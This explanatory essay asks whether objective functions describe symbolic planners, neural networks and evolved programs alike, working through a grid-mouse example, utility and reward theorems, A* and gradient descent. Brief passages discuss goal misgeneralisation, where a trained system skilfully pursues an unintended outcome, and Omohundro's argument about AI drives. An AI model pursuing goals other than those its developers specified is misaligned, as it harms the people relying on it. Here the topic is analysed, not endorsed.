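# Does the objective-function paradigm apply equally to symbolic AI, neural networks and evolutionary computing?

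## The claim and the distinctions needed to test it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computer science that builds machines for tasks such as planning, recognising images, playing games and holding conversations. Its methods appear to have little in common, and writers who want one account of them all usually describe them using an objective function, a rule that gives each candidate a score. The aim is to make that score as high or as low as possible. A candidate might be a route, a setting of the numbers inside a neural network, or a member of an artificial population.

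Reference works tend to say that symbolic AI systems, which work with explicit facts and rules, often use an explicit goal function, and that the paradigm also applies to neural networks and evolutionary computing, where the function goes by other names. The word "applies" covers two claims, that people use an objective function to make each kind of system and that each finished system then has that function as its goal. The first can be true when the second is false, just as a breeder may select puppies by coat colour for twenty generations without any puppy having coat colour as a goal.

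Stuart Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls the general view the standard model of AI. People define the objectives and the machine works out how to achieve them, and a machine is intelligent to the extent that one can expect its actions to achieve its objectives. A search program for a predictable environment receives a cost function and a goal criterion, and finds the lowest-cost sequence of actions that ends in a goal state. A reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, receives a reward function and a discount factor (a number that makes later rewards count for less), and learns the way of acting with the highest expected total of discounted rewards. Russell finds the same pattern outside AI. Control theorists minimise cost functions, statisticians minimise an expected loss, and economists maximise the utility of individuals or the welfare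 of groups.

Russell's examples do not include evolutionary computing, though breeding programs according to their scores seems to fit the standard model easily. He does include logic programs that apply the rules of a tax code or a benefits system, which are harder to fit because it is not obvious what such a program maximises. The program derives conclusions from rules, and saying that its objective is to answer correctly may only be an observer's description of it. Russell sets out the model in order to argue against it, because he thinks people can seldom specify their objectives completely and correctly.

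### Three families and five words for a score

Symbolic AI represents a problem in explicit statements and reaches answers by inference or search. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) give the example of early medical expert systems, in which developers encode the knowledge of many doctors and the program draws conclusions from a patient's symptoms. Planners and older chess programs are also symbolic AI. The OECD's *What is AI?* notes that engineers gave the chess computer Deep Blue the rules of the game, which are enough to make legal moves but not good ones. Deep Blue found good moves largely by searching through future positions during play.

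A neural network is a large, layered calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training program sets the weights by measuring the network's error on examples, shifting each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeating this many times. This procedure is called gradient descent. An email filter can learn this way from messages that people have labelled as spam or not spam. A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in existing text. Where there are no correct answers to copy, as when a robot arm learns to grasp, the training program can use rewards instead.

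Evolutionary computing keeps a population of candidate solutions, each described by a string of values that serves as its genome. A program tests every candidate, discards the low scorers, copies the high scorers with random changes, often mixes the strings of two parents, and repeats the process with the new generation.

The families overlap. A genome can list the weights of a neural network, in which case breeding replaces gradient descent. Symbolic systems can also learn. The OECD mentions decision trees, where an algorithm derives a tree of logical conditions from data.

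Each family has its own vocabulary. A symbolic search or planning program uses a goal test, a yes-or-no condition on states that does not by itself rank one success above another. Training a neural network reduces its error, as measured by a loss function. *Optimization and Deep Learning*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, treats the loss as the objective function of an optimisation problem and notes that flipping its sign turns minimisation into maximisation. A reward function gives a reinforcement learning system numbers for its experiences, and training raises their expected total. A fitness function determines which members of a population leave descendants, though selection sometimes doesn't need a number, since comparing two candidates is enough to choose a parent.

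A utility function can be a description that somebody works out afterwards from an agent's choices, whereas loss, reward and fitness functions are normally code that somebody writes before the system exists. Texts that list all of these as synonyms omit this difference, which the history of utility explains. As Russell tells it, the seventeenth-century philosopher Antoine Arnauld proposed that people should maximise the expected value of outcomes, and Daniel Bernoulli later moved that value from money to an internal quantity, utility. In the twentieth century, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern started from preferences instead. They showed that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain rules (one is that whoever prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C), one can assign numbers to outcomes so that the agent always chooses the gamble with the higher expected number. These numbers are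 the agent's utilities.

### A mouse, a grid and some cheese

A simulated mouse moves around a three-by-three grid with cheese in the top right square. It can step up, down, left or right, and a step into a wall leaves it where it is.

A programmer who builds a planner writes a goal test, such as "the mouse is in the top right square", and a description of what each move does. If the mouse starts in the bottom left corner, six of the 4⁴ = 256 possible sequences of four moves end on that square, and no shorter sequence does. To turn the test into a score, let J(p) be 1 if the plan p passes the test and 0 if it does not. The planner then needs to find any plan that scores 1. If the programmer also wants a short route, J(p) can be minus the number of moves for plans that pass the test, and minus infinity for the rest.

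A neural network with weights w takes the mouse's square as input and outputs a probability for each of the four moves. The reward is 1 for the move that reaches the cheese, which ends the run, and 0 for every other move, with a discount factor of 0.9. A mouse that arrives on move T therefore scores 0.9^(T−1), about 0.73 for four moves and 0.59 for six, and a mouse that never arrives scores 0. J(w) is the expected score from a random starting square. The training program estimates from a batch of runs which small changes to w would raise J(w), makes them, and runs the mouse again, without comparing all possible weights.

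If the programmer has recordings of a skilled mouse, another option is to use a loss. A common choice is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability that the network gives to the recorded move. For a single move, −ln q is 0.69 when q is 0.5 and 0.11 when q is 0.9. J(w) is then minus the loss. This formula doesn't include the cheese, so the score depends only on how closely the network matches the recorded mouse, regardless of that mouse's goal.

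In a population, each genome g is a list of eight moves, one for each square without cheese. The fitness J(g) is the number of trials out of ten, each from a random starting square, in which the mouse reaches the cheese within eight moves. The program might score fifty genomes, keep the best ten and refill the population with altered copies of them. Of the 4⁸ = 65,536 possible genomes, 192 lead to the cheese from every square, so they always score ten. Others can score ten by luck. A genome that fails from only one square does so about 26 per cent of the time.

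All of these have the form "find the x that maximises J(x)", which mathematicians write as argmax J(x). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* gives a general version that it takes from Russell's earlier work. Let f be an agent function, which turns whatever the agent has perceived into an action. Let E be a class of environments, and U a performance measure that scores the sequence of states the agent's behaviour produces. V(f, E, U) is the expected score. The perfectly rational agent is then

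f_opt = argmax over f of V(f, E, U).

Usually nobody can build it. An algorithm for invincible chess is easy to specify and not feasible to run. So Russell restricts the search to the programs P that can run on a given machine M:

P_opt = argmax over P of V(Agent(P, M), E, U),

where Agent(P, M) is the agent function that P produces on M.

In both formulas, U is external to the agent. It scores what the agent brings about, and the mathematics does not require f or P to contain a copy of U, calculate it, or represent cheese in any way. A genome that consists only of eight moves can be the best possible controller for this grid.

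The form also fits any x, because we can always choose a J that gives x a score of 1 and everything else 0. A system's fit to the form is therefore weak evidence about the system unless there is an independent reason to choose that J. The choice of J matters even when everyone agrees that the mouse should get the cheese. Of the 192 reliable genomes, only 16 take a shortest path from every square. The discounted reward is higher for those 16 than for the other 176, while the ten-trial fitness is the same for all 192.

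The larger differences between the families lie in where J sits and when a computer uses it.

| | Planner | Network trained on reward | Evolved population |
|---|---|---|---|
| What x is | A sequence of moves | A setting of the weights | A genome |
| What J is in the example | Pass or fail on the goal test, minus the cost of moves if the programmer adds one | Expected discounted reward | Successes in ten trials |
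| When the computer consults J | While acting, for each new problem | In training | In breeding, before each round of selection |
| Whether the finished system contains J | Yes, as code that a programmer can read and edit | Not by construction; the weights may or may not hold something like it | Not by construction; this genome holds only moves |

These are typical cases, and each column has exceptions. Some learning systems keep training after release, so J stays in use. On the symbolic side, the OECD gives the example of a driving system with the rule "If the traffic light is red, stop." The designers wanted to avoid accidents and comply with the law, but neither aim appears in the program, which has rules where the planner has a J.

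### The specified objective and the pursued goal

The specified objective is the function that people write down to search for, train or breed a system. The pursued goal is the outcome, if any, that the finished system steers towards when circumstances change. The definition includes changed circumstances because observing a system in its usual surroundings often doesn't reveal which of several outcomes it steers towards.

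If the cheese is moved to the top left square, a planner whose goal test is "the mouse is on the square with the cheese" makes a new plan and gets there. The planner described above, whose test is "the mouse is in the top right square", goes to an empty corner. It does exactly what the programmer wrote, but the programmer specified the wrong goal. Russell worries about this kind of failure.

Now suppose that the network can see the cheese as well as the mouse, but that the cheese was always in the top right corner during training. Weights that produce "go to the cheese" and weights that produce "go to the top right" received the same reward on every run, so J(w) was the same for both. If the cheese is then moved and the trained mouse runs skilfully to the empty corner, the reward function is not at fault, because it rewarded reaching the cheese. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation,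 which means that the system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for an outcome other than the specified objective.

The genome has no input for the cheese, so moving the cheese cannot change what the mouse does. But if the genome is one of the 192, the mouse will reach the top right corner from any starting square, which is a kind of steering. Whether the mouse is pursuing the corner or only following a list that happens to lead there depends on what counts as having a goal.

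Russell writes that the dangerous fixed objectives of future machines "will be ones that we ourselves have inserted". This is true of a planner by construction, but people training a neural network insert a reward or loss into the training program, and we need further evidence to show that the weights encode the same objective. His argument may not need more than that, since he wants to show that badly specified objectives are enough to cause catastrophe. But he does assume that a machine will pursue the objective people specified.

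Official definitions of AI have had to allow for the same gap. The OECD's 2019 definition referred to "human-defined" objectives. In November 2023, member countries approved a revision, clarified in a memorandum (OECD, 2024), that refers instead to "explicit or implicit objectives". According to the organisation's explainer, objectives can be implicit in training data, in which case the engineer may not know what they are, but the setting of objectives can always be traced back to a human.

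The AI Act uses the same phrase. The European Commission interprets explicit objectives as those that developers encode directly in the system, and implicit objectives as goals that an observer may deduce from the system's behaviour or underlying assumptions. Its guidelines also distinguish objectives from the intended purpose, which is the use the provider has in mind. For example, a company's virtual assistant may have the objective of giving accurate answers and the intended purpose of supporting a particular department's work. A broad notion of objective makes sense for a law that has to cover many techniques, but it does not settle what any given system pursues. An observer who watched the mouse only during training could conclude with equal justification that it was pursuing the cheese or the top right corner.

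Testing the claim about the three families requires answering three questions. The first is whether people can write every goal as an objective function. This is harder than the mouse example suggests, because a person may want both cheese and safety without having a rate at which to trade them, and a single number imposes one. Steve Omohundro argues that agents with inconsistent preferences waste resources, which is one reason to think that capable systems will end up with such a number anyway.

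One question is whether the process maximises the objective. A planner can prove that no route shorter than four moves exists, whereas gradient descent and breeding make local changes and may stop well short of the best. Another question is which objective to check. Training reduces the error on a finite set of examples, but Dive into Deep Learning stresses that the people who train networks want a model that suits the task and does well on new data.

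Another question is whether the product pursues the objective. A programmer can answer this for the planner by reading the code. For a network or an evolved controller, somebody has to test its behavior by moving the cheese, or look inside the system for whatever guides its moves. People may still disagree about what should count as having a goal.

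## What theorems show about writing goals as a single number

Omohundro (2008) argues in *The basic AI drives* that advanced AI systems of any design will come to represent their goals as utility functions. In his talk on the paper, he includes neural networks, theorem provers and genetic algorithms among these designs (Omohundro, 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*, transcript). If he is right, the differences between the three families will matter less as systems become more capable, because all three will come to have an objective function as their goal.

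He starts by defining an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. A powerful enough system can change its own software, and each change affects everything it does from then on. Its builders may have left the goal implicit in an algorithm. But a system that can predict the effects of its actions will foresee that later versions of itself will also make changes, and that those changes are more likely to serve its present goal if the goal is clear. So the system has a reason to make the goal explicit. Goals also conflict. A robot that plays both chess and checkers has to weigh one against the other whenever it acts, and a utility function supplies the weights.

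Omohundro then argues that inconsistent weights leave an agent worse off. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis can drive between them for ever, using up fuel without becoming better off by its own standards. Other agents can exploit it by charging for each move. Markets and natural selection remove such weaknesses only when a competitor is already exploiting them, but a self-improving system can look for every weakness in itself and remove those it can fix without using too many resources. He concludes that, in the limit, this process produces the rational agent of economic theory, which behaves as if it maximises expected utility.

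The last step relies on a theorem about preferences, so the argument is limited by what that theorem assumes and what it proves.

### From preferences to a number

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about choices between lotteries, which assign a probability to each possible outcome. Suppose a customer is waiting for a parcel that may arrive today, arrive tomorrow or get lost. The theorem applies only if her preferences satisfy four rules, called axioms.

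Completeness means that for any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she must also prefer A to C, which rules out Omohundro's circle of cities. Continuity means that if she prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to her as B.

Independence is the least obvious axiom. Someone who prefers A to B must also prefer a coin toss between A and C to the same coin toss between B and C, however the coin is weighted. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, justify this by imagining that somebody has already tossed the coin and hidden the result. If it landed on C, her choice makes no difference; otherwise she is choosing between A and B, and she prefers A.

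The axioms are enough to construct the utilities. We can give "today" a utility of 1 and "lost" a utility of 0. By continuity, some lottery between these two is as good to the customer as "tomorrow". If that lottery has a 0.8 chance of today and a 0.2 chance of a lost parcel, "tomorrow" gets a utility of 0.8. Suppose the customer instead faces an even chance of today or tomorrow. By independence, we can replace "tomorrow" with the equivalent lottery. This leaves a 0.9 chance of today and a 0.1 chance of a lost parcel, so the utility is 0.9, the average of 1 and 0.8. A lottery's utility is always the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities, which is why an agent with such preferences chooses as if it maximises expected utility. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as with temperature scales.

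An agent that satisfied the axioms by following a long list of rules would have a utility function, just like an agent that multiplied probabilities by utilities.

### From a utility to a reward at each step

Reinforcement learning needs more than this, because a reward function gives rewards during a run and the system has to maximise their total. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal.

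*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) works out when the hypothesis is true. It takes outcomes to be histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and goals to be preferences between lotteries over histories. If these preferences satisfy the four axioms, every history has a utility, and one could define the reward for each step as the utility that the step adds. That would confirm the hypothesis only weakly, because the reward for a step could then depend on everything that came before it. Most learning algorithms use Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest observation and action.

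Bowling and colleagues therefore add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Let t be a single step, let A and B be two ways in which things could continue, and let t·A be the history that starts with t and continues with A. Each step has a discount γ(t) between 0 and 1. The axiom is an indifference between two lotteries:

1/(1+γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) B ~ 1/(1+γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) A.

Written with utilities, it becomes much simpler:

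u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)].

Putting t in front of two continuations may shrink the difference between them, but it has to shrink every difference by the same factor and can never reverse one. The reward follows quickly. Let B be the empty history, with a utility of 0. Then u(t·A) = u(t) + γ(t)u(A), and we can call u(t) the reward r(t). Applying this rule to each step in turn gives

u = r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃) + …,

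which is a discounted sum of rewards. The theorem is that a Markov reward that represents the preferences exists if and only if the preferences satisfy all five axioms.

The discount can differ from step to step, so the result covers several standard objectives. A γ of 1 everywhere gives a plain total, a constant γ below 1 gives the kind of discounting the simulated mouse had, and a γ of 0 marks the end of an episode. Each choice affects the goal. For example, if γ is always 1 and two histories are equally likely, the agent must be indifferent to which one is delayed, even if one is far better than the other.

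The preferences in the theorem can belong to the agent or to its designer, who may observe things that the agent cannot. If they belong to the designer, the theorem is about specified objectives. It then applies equally to a planner, a network and an evolved controller, because it does not refer to weights, programs or genomes. Bowling and colleagues answer the familiar objection that people often choose irrationally by separating the statement of a goal from the behaviour of whoever pursues it. On their account, a person who breaks the axioms every day could still write down a goal that satisfies them. This leaves open whether all our goals satisfy the axioms.

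### Goals that break an axiom

A light alternates between red and green regardless of what an agent does. At each change, the agent presses a left or right button, and someone in another room who sees only the button presses has to work out the colour. Two policies are useful to that person, pressing left for red and right for green, or the reverse. The other two, always pressing left and always pressing right, are useless. Can a reward for each combination of colour and button make both useful policies better than both useless ones?

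Let the rewards be a for left on red, b for right on red, c for left on green and d for right on green. Over one red and one green light, the four policies earn:

| Press on red | Press on green | Acceptable? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Right | Yes | a + d |
| Right | Left | Yes | b + c |
| Left | Left | No | a + c |
| Right | Right | No | b + d |

The two acceptable policies earn a + b + c + d in total, and so do the two unacceptable ones. If each acceptable policy earned more than either unacceptable one, the first total would be larger, so no reward can rank the policies this way. Discounting doesn't change this, because it multiplies all the rewards on red by one constant and all those on green by another, which leaves the two totals equal.

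David Abel and Will Dabney, who also worked on the reward theorem, published this kind of counterexample with five other researchers in 2021. Bowling and colleagues attribute it to a violation of the fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, under which an earlier step cannot reverse the ranking of what follows. The better button to press on green, left or right, is the one the agent didn't press on red, so the earlier press reverses the ranking.

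A designer can fix this by including the previous press in the state and giving a reward of 1 whenever the new press differs from it. Both codes then receive 1 every time the light changes, and the useless policies receive nothing. So the counterexample shows a limit on rewards for a given set of states, which a designer can often get around by giving the reward function a memory. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) informally restates the 2021 result as holding in every finite environment. This is slightly too strong, because with only one state, a designer can express any set of acceptable actions by giving each of them a reward of 1.

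Some goals that involve risk need the same repair. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 on a coin toss, then chooses to receive another 0 or 1. The designer scores a policy by its average total minus four times the variance. Always choosing 1 scores 1.5 − 4 × 0.25 = 0.5. Choosing the opposite of the first number makes the total 1 every time and scores 1. The best choice depends on the first number, so a reward function that does not depend on that number cannot single out the best policy.

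The 2021 work also includes a case that memory does not solve, in which a designer may care what an agent would do in a state it never reaches. Two policies that differ only in that state produce identical histories, so every reward function gives them the same total. Bowling and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that any preference between policies comes from a preference between the histories they produce. The assumption is reasonable for goals about the world, but it matters when the subject is a pursued goal. If the cheese never moves during training, the mouse's behaviour on a grid where it does move does not affect the total reward that training increases.

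Independence is harder to repair. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) argues that many goals of living things violate it. An organism dies if its temperature, acidity or another vital quantity goes too far out of range, so its drives work more like limits to stay within than quantities to maximise. One of the paper's examples is an animal that gathers food while keeping the risk to its survival under a limit.

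Suppose foraging brings in 10 units of food at a risk of 0.2, and hiding brings in none at no risk. The expected risk may not exceed 0.1, and within that limit more food is better.

| | Expected food | Expected risk | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forage | 10 | 0.2 | No |
| Hide | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Toss a fair coin | 5 | 0.1 | Yes |

The coin toss between hiding and foraging is better than either option alone, which violates independence. Hiding is better than foraging, because foraging breaks the limit. Under independence, mixing each option evenly with hiding should leave that order unchanged. Mixing hiding with itself gives hiding, and mixing foraging with hiding gives the coin toss, so hiding should be at least as good as the coin toss. Expected utility cannot represent a preference for the coin toss, because the utility of a mixture is an average of the two options' utilities,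 and an average cannot exceed both.

Continuity fails too, because no mixture of the coin toss and foraging is exactly as good as hiding. The coin toss alone is better than hiding, but mixing in any extra foraging, however little, takes the risk over the limit and makes the mixture worse than hiding.

Subtracting a penalty for risk from the food score doesn't make the coin toss the only best policy, whatever the size of the penalty. If the penalty is 50 units of food per unit of risk, foraging scores 10 − 50 × 0.2 = 0 and hiding also scores 0. Every mixture of the two then ties, including constant foraging, which violates the goal. With any lower penalty the best policy is to forage all the time, and with any higher penalty it is to hide all the time.

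A defender of scalar reward could reply that the goal is incoherent. Once the coin has landed on foraging, the animal faces a risk of 0.2, which the limit was supposed to prevent. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's hidden coin illustrates this well for a single animal on a single day. The argument is less convincing for, say, a regulator who limits the expected number of accidents across a fleet of vehicles, because the regulator cares about the policy as a whole.

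Another reply is to change what counts as an outcome. If the animal keeps a record of its accumulated risk, the reward function can impose a large penalty when the season's total exceeds the limit. Foraging on alternate days then scores higher than always foraging or always hiding, and the animal doesn't need to toss a coin. The designer can again express the goal as a single number, but the goal is slightly different because it limits the recorded risk of each season instead of the average over coin tosses.

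Hamidi and Deacon concede to defenders of the reward hypothesis that a fixed formula can combine several drives into one number, and that if the importance of each drive varies with circumstances, the state can include those circumstances. So a taxi company that wants safety, punctuality and low fuel use is a counterexample only if it refuses to accept any rate of exchange between these aims, or places limits on expected quantities. Having three aims is not enough.

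Hamidi and Deacon's claim that evolution violates completeness seems weaker to me than the foraging case would suggest. They separate an organism's instrumental goals, such as regulating its temperature, from the terminal goal they serve, which is self-persistence. Organisms in different niches persist in different ways, and there is no fact about whether grass is better than grasshoppers. Evolution keeps producing solutions that nobody can rank against each other, and an organism only has to be good enough to survive. They conclude that no scalar reward can represent the terminal goal.

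Completeness allows ties, but being unable to compare two things differs from being indifferent between them. Someone who is indifferent between two jobs will take whichever offers an extra pound, while someone who cannot compare them may still be undecided after the offer. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) doubt that the values of a walk on the beach and a breakfast share a common scale, and a designer who writes a reward function for both has to invent one.

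Evolution is a less clear case, because the completeness axiom is about preferences and natural selection may not have any. Grass, for example, never has to choose between being grass and being a grasshopper. A survival threshold is still a complete ranking, in which every viable organism scores 1 and every other organism scores 0. So a standard of "good enough" doesn't show that completeness fails, and the argument has to rest on the niches alone. Hamidi and Deacon want to describe an open-ended kind of adaptation that the reward hypothesis was not designed to capture, and they say they are not contesting the hypothesis on its own terms. Artificial evolution has open-ended methods too, such as novelty search, which selects for behaviour unlike what came before.

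### Goal tests and rewards

Symbolic planners start from a logical condition, and turning it into a number can add preferences that the condition did not contain. If a program gives a reward of 1 when a plan first passes the goal test and then ends the run, the expected reward is the probability of success, so the translation is faithful. Discounting adds a preference for speed. Suppose that a safe route always reaches the cheese in ten moves, while a risky route reaches it in three moves 60 per cent of the time and otherwise never. With a discount factor of 0.9, the safe route scores 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. The risky route scores 0.6 × 0.9², or about 0.49, which is higher even though this route is less likely to pass the test.

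Abel and Ho compare such ways of writing goals using a distinction from linguistics. The syntax of a goal is its form, such as a formula or a table of rewards, and its semantics is the ranking of policies it stands for. In their comparison, first-order logic, which planners use to describe desired states, has the same expressive power as Markov reward, and temporal logic, which adds terms such as "next" and "eventually", has more. "Fetch the cheese and then return to the bottom left corner" is a temporal goal. A reward that depends only on the mouse's square and move is the same whether the mouse reaches the corner with the cheese or without it. As with the coloured lights, adding one remembered fact to the state, here whether the mouse has fetched the cheese, solves the problem.

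Languages with equal expressive power can still differ in how easy they are to use. Markov rewards suit dynamic programming, which works out the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. Logical goals are easy to combine, because a programmer can join two conditions with "and". Adding two rewards does not require both goals to be met. If each goal earns a reward of 1, a plan that is certain to achieve exactly one goal scores 1, while a plan with a 45 per cent chance of achieving both and otherwise neither scores 0.9 on average. The sum therefore favours the plan that can never achieve both. However, Abel and Ho point to work that defines "and", "or" and "not" for rewards under some modest assumptions.

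Combining behaviours works even worse. Abel and Ho describe a rat that can reach a large cheese by way of either a small blue one or a small pink one. Averaging the two routes might send the rat straight to the large cheese, missing both small ones. To get a rat that collects all three, one has to combine the goals first and then work out the route. A planner allows this because its goal is a separate piece of text, but a genome that contains only moves has no goal to combine.

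Different reward functions can also express the same goal. Suppose a programmer encourages the mouse by adding a reward of 0.1 for each step towards the cheese. If the run is long enough and there is no discounting, the mouse can then earn an unlimited amount by stepping back and forth. If each step away subtracts 0.1, the gains and losses cancel, and the total bonus depends only on where the mouse starts and ends. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that bonuses with this general form, a difference between the "potentials" of two states, leave the best behaviour unchanged. A reward function of this kind found in a program is therefore only one of many ways to write the goal.

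### A reward for every policy

Rewards cannot express every goal, but, as with the score J in the mouse example, one can always choose a reward that makes a given candidate the best. For a deterministic policy π, which assigns one action to each state, define

r(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise.

The policy earns 1 at every step, the most any policy can earn. A genome that moves the mouse left from every square perfectly maximises the reward for moving left, even though the mouse ends up pushing against a wall for ever. If a policy depends on the past, the reward can depend on the past in the same way. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes a similar point about observers, who can explain any history of behaviour with a utility function that rates that history above all others.

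This is consistent with the coloured-lights example, where a reward can single out either of the two useful codes but cannot rank both above the useless policies.

*Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2018) uses this result to argue against the idea that intelligence alone implies having goals. If all behaviour maximises some utility function, and some behaviour is not directed at a goal, then maximising a utility function does not make a system goal-directed.

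Omohundro's circular driver is wasting fuel if her preferences are between cities, but if they are between whole journeys, she may simply prefer the circular one and lose nothing by her own standards. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem applies to either set of outcomes and provides no basis for choosing between them. Calling her irrational therefore assumes that she cares about where she ends up.

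So Omohundro cannot use the theorem to infer that a system has a goal from the fact that it is powerful. He does not quite try to, because his definition of an intelligent system already includes trying to accomplish a goal. Given that assumption, foresight and the ability to self-modify, a system would plausibly try to make its goal explicit and avoid waste. But among neural networks and evolved programs, his phrase "of any design" then covers only those that already pursue goals, and whether training or breeding produces such systems is the question in dispute.

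Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that the arguments describe a pressure, rather than a necessity, to consistently make favoured outcomes more likely. One can also defend Omohundro by looking at how people train systems. Most training rewards results, and an agent that drives in circles will usually score badly, so training should weed out preferences for circular journeys. This seems a better argument than the theorem, but it is a different one. It depends on which behaviours people reward and what training does to a system, and experiments could show it to be wrong. Shah does not rule it out, because he treats the claim that humans are likely to build goal-directed agents separately from the claim he rejects.

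### What a theorem can recover from behaviour

An agent's behaviour can still reveal something about its internals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent receives goals as input and succeeds at a wide enough range of them, it must have learned a predictive model of its environment. This model gives the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state. The proof assumes that the agent is competent, but not that it satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms or has a particular architecture.

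The method gives the agent choices between incompatible sub-goals. Suppose somebody wants to know how often a lever opens a door. She asks the agent to make the door open either more than 30 times in 100 pulls or at most 30 times, and the agent's first action commits it to one option. A competent agent will usually choose the likelier one. She can repeat the question with different cut-offs to find where the choice switches, and so estimate the probability that a pull opens the door.

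The theorem limits the error of such estimates. Let P be the true probability of a transition, n the largest number of sub-goals in a sequence that the agent can handle, and δ its maximum failure rate, measured relative to the best possible agent. The error is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For a transition with probability 0.5 and an agent with a δ of 0.1, the limit is about 0.075 when n is 101 and about 0.024 when n is 1,001. An agent that handles longer tasks must therefore have a more accurate model, even if it often fails. The result requires more than one step of foresight, since Richens and colleagues also prove that nobody can extract a useful model from the policy of an agent that is optimal only for goals due immediately after its first action.

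The proof assumes an idealised environment with finitely many states, each reachable from every other, fixed transition probabilities, and an agent that observes the state fully. "Contains" here means that the agent's choices across all the goals determine the model, but the proof does not locate the model in a network's weights. In experiments, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate models even from agents that strongly violated the competence assumption.

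This result is much more informative than the existence of some utility function, because an agent that always moved left would fail the test. But it concerns what the agent knows about the world. The tester supplies every goal, and the proof uses those goals to work out the agent's model of the world. Inferring a goal from behaviour normally requires a model of the world, and even then a reward for following the agent's policy will always fit. A network that reaches whichever square its user names must have learned how moves work on the grid, but the theorem does not establish what it would steer towards if nobody named a square.

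## What theorems show about search, gradient descent and evolution as optimisers

Once a designer has written a goal as a number, a computer still has to look for candidates that score well. Some search programs are guaranteed to find the best candidate, as the phrase "maximising an objective function" suggests, but neural network training and evolutionary algorithms have weaker guarantees. When several systems learn at once, there may be no single score to raise.

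### Search with a proof

A* (pronounced "A-star") is an algorithm for finding cheap routes through a network of states, such as the squares of the mouse's grid. It keeps a list of partial routes and repeatedly takes the most promising one off the list. If that route ends at the goal, A* returns it and stops. Otherwise it adds every extension of the route by one step to the list. The most promising route is the one with the lowest value of

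f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where n is the state the route has reached, g(n) is the cost of getting there, and h(n) is an estimate of the remaining cost. For the mouse, h can be the number of rows plus the number of columns between it and the cheese. If there are walls in the way this estimate may be too low, but it is never too high.

A* always returns a cheapest route if its estimate h is admissible, meaning that it is never too high. Suppose the cheapest route costs C. Until A* stops, its list contains the beginning of a route with that cost. The total f for that beginning is at most C, because g is its true cost and h doesn't overestimate the rest. A complete route that costs more than C has an f equal to its cost, since nothing remains to estimate. A* therefore takes the beginning of the cheapest route off the list first, so it cannot stop at the more expensive one.

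The proof fails if h overestimates the remaining distance. Suppose one corridor leads to the cheese in four moves and another in six. Halfway along the short corridor the true remaining distance is 2, but if h is 5 there, the total is 2 + 5 = 7. The long corridor has a total of 6, so A* returns that one. Programmers sometimes accept such errors to save time, multiplying an admissible estimate by some k above 1 so that the search heads more directly for the goal. Any initial part of the shortest route then has a total of at most kC, where C is that route's length, so the route A* returns is at most k times as long as the shortest.

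The proof also assumes that a route exists, that each state has finitely many next steps, that every step adds at least some fixed positive amount to the total being minimised, and that the computer doesn't run out of time or memory. Memory is often the problem in practice, because in the worst case the list grows exponentially with the length of the solution. With 30 options at each step, there are about 590 trillion (30¹⁰) sequences of ten steps. Some versions of A* discard the least promising routes when memory is full, and can then guarantee only the best solution that fits in memory. A proven optimum is optimal only according to the program's description of what each move does and how much it adds to the total.

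### What gradient descent guarantees

The weights of a neural network can take any value, so a program cannot list the possible next steps. Gradient descent instead uses the local slope of the loss. If ℓ(w) is the loss for weights w, each update is

w_new = w − α∇ℓ(w).

The gradient ∇ℓ(w) gives the rate at which the loss rises as each weight increases, and α is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Weissmann (2026), in *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods*, proves that a small enough step of this kind lowers the loss. By calculus, the new loss is

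ℓ(w) − α|∇ℓ(w)|² + a remainder that shrinks faster than α,

so for small α the second term outweighs the remainder, unless the gradient is zero. Nothing in the update compares w with distant weights that might be much better.

A loss with two weights, x and y, shows where the process can end:

ℓ(x, y) = ½x² + ¼y⁴ − ½y².

The example loss has equally low minima at (0, 1) and (0, −1). Between them, at (0, 0), is a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some directions. With a small learning rate α, gradient descent ends at the saddle only if y starts at exactly 0, which has zero probability with a random start. *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2017) uses this example and proves more generally that if M is the largest curvature of the loss anywhere and α is below 1/M, the starting points that lead to such saddles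 have a total volume of zero.

Gradient descent can avoid saddles and still miss the best weights. If we add y/10 to the loss, the minimum near y = −1 has a loss of about −0.35 and the one near y = 1 has a loss of about −0.15. Gradient descent with small steps still goes to the worse minimum from any start with y above about 0.10. Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues note in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (2016) that finding even a local minimum of a general function is NP-hard in the worst case, so nobody expects a fast method to exist. Their theorem excludes the hard cases by assuming that every saddle has a direction in which the loss curves downwards.

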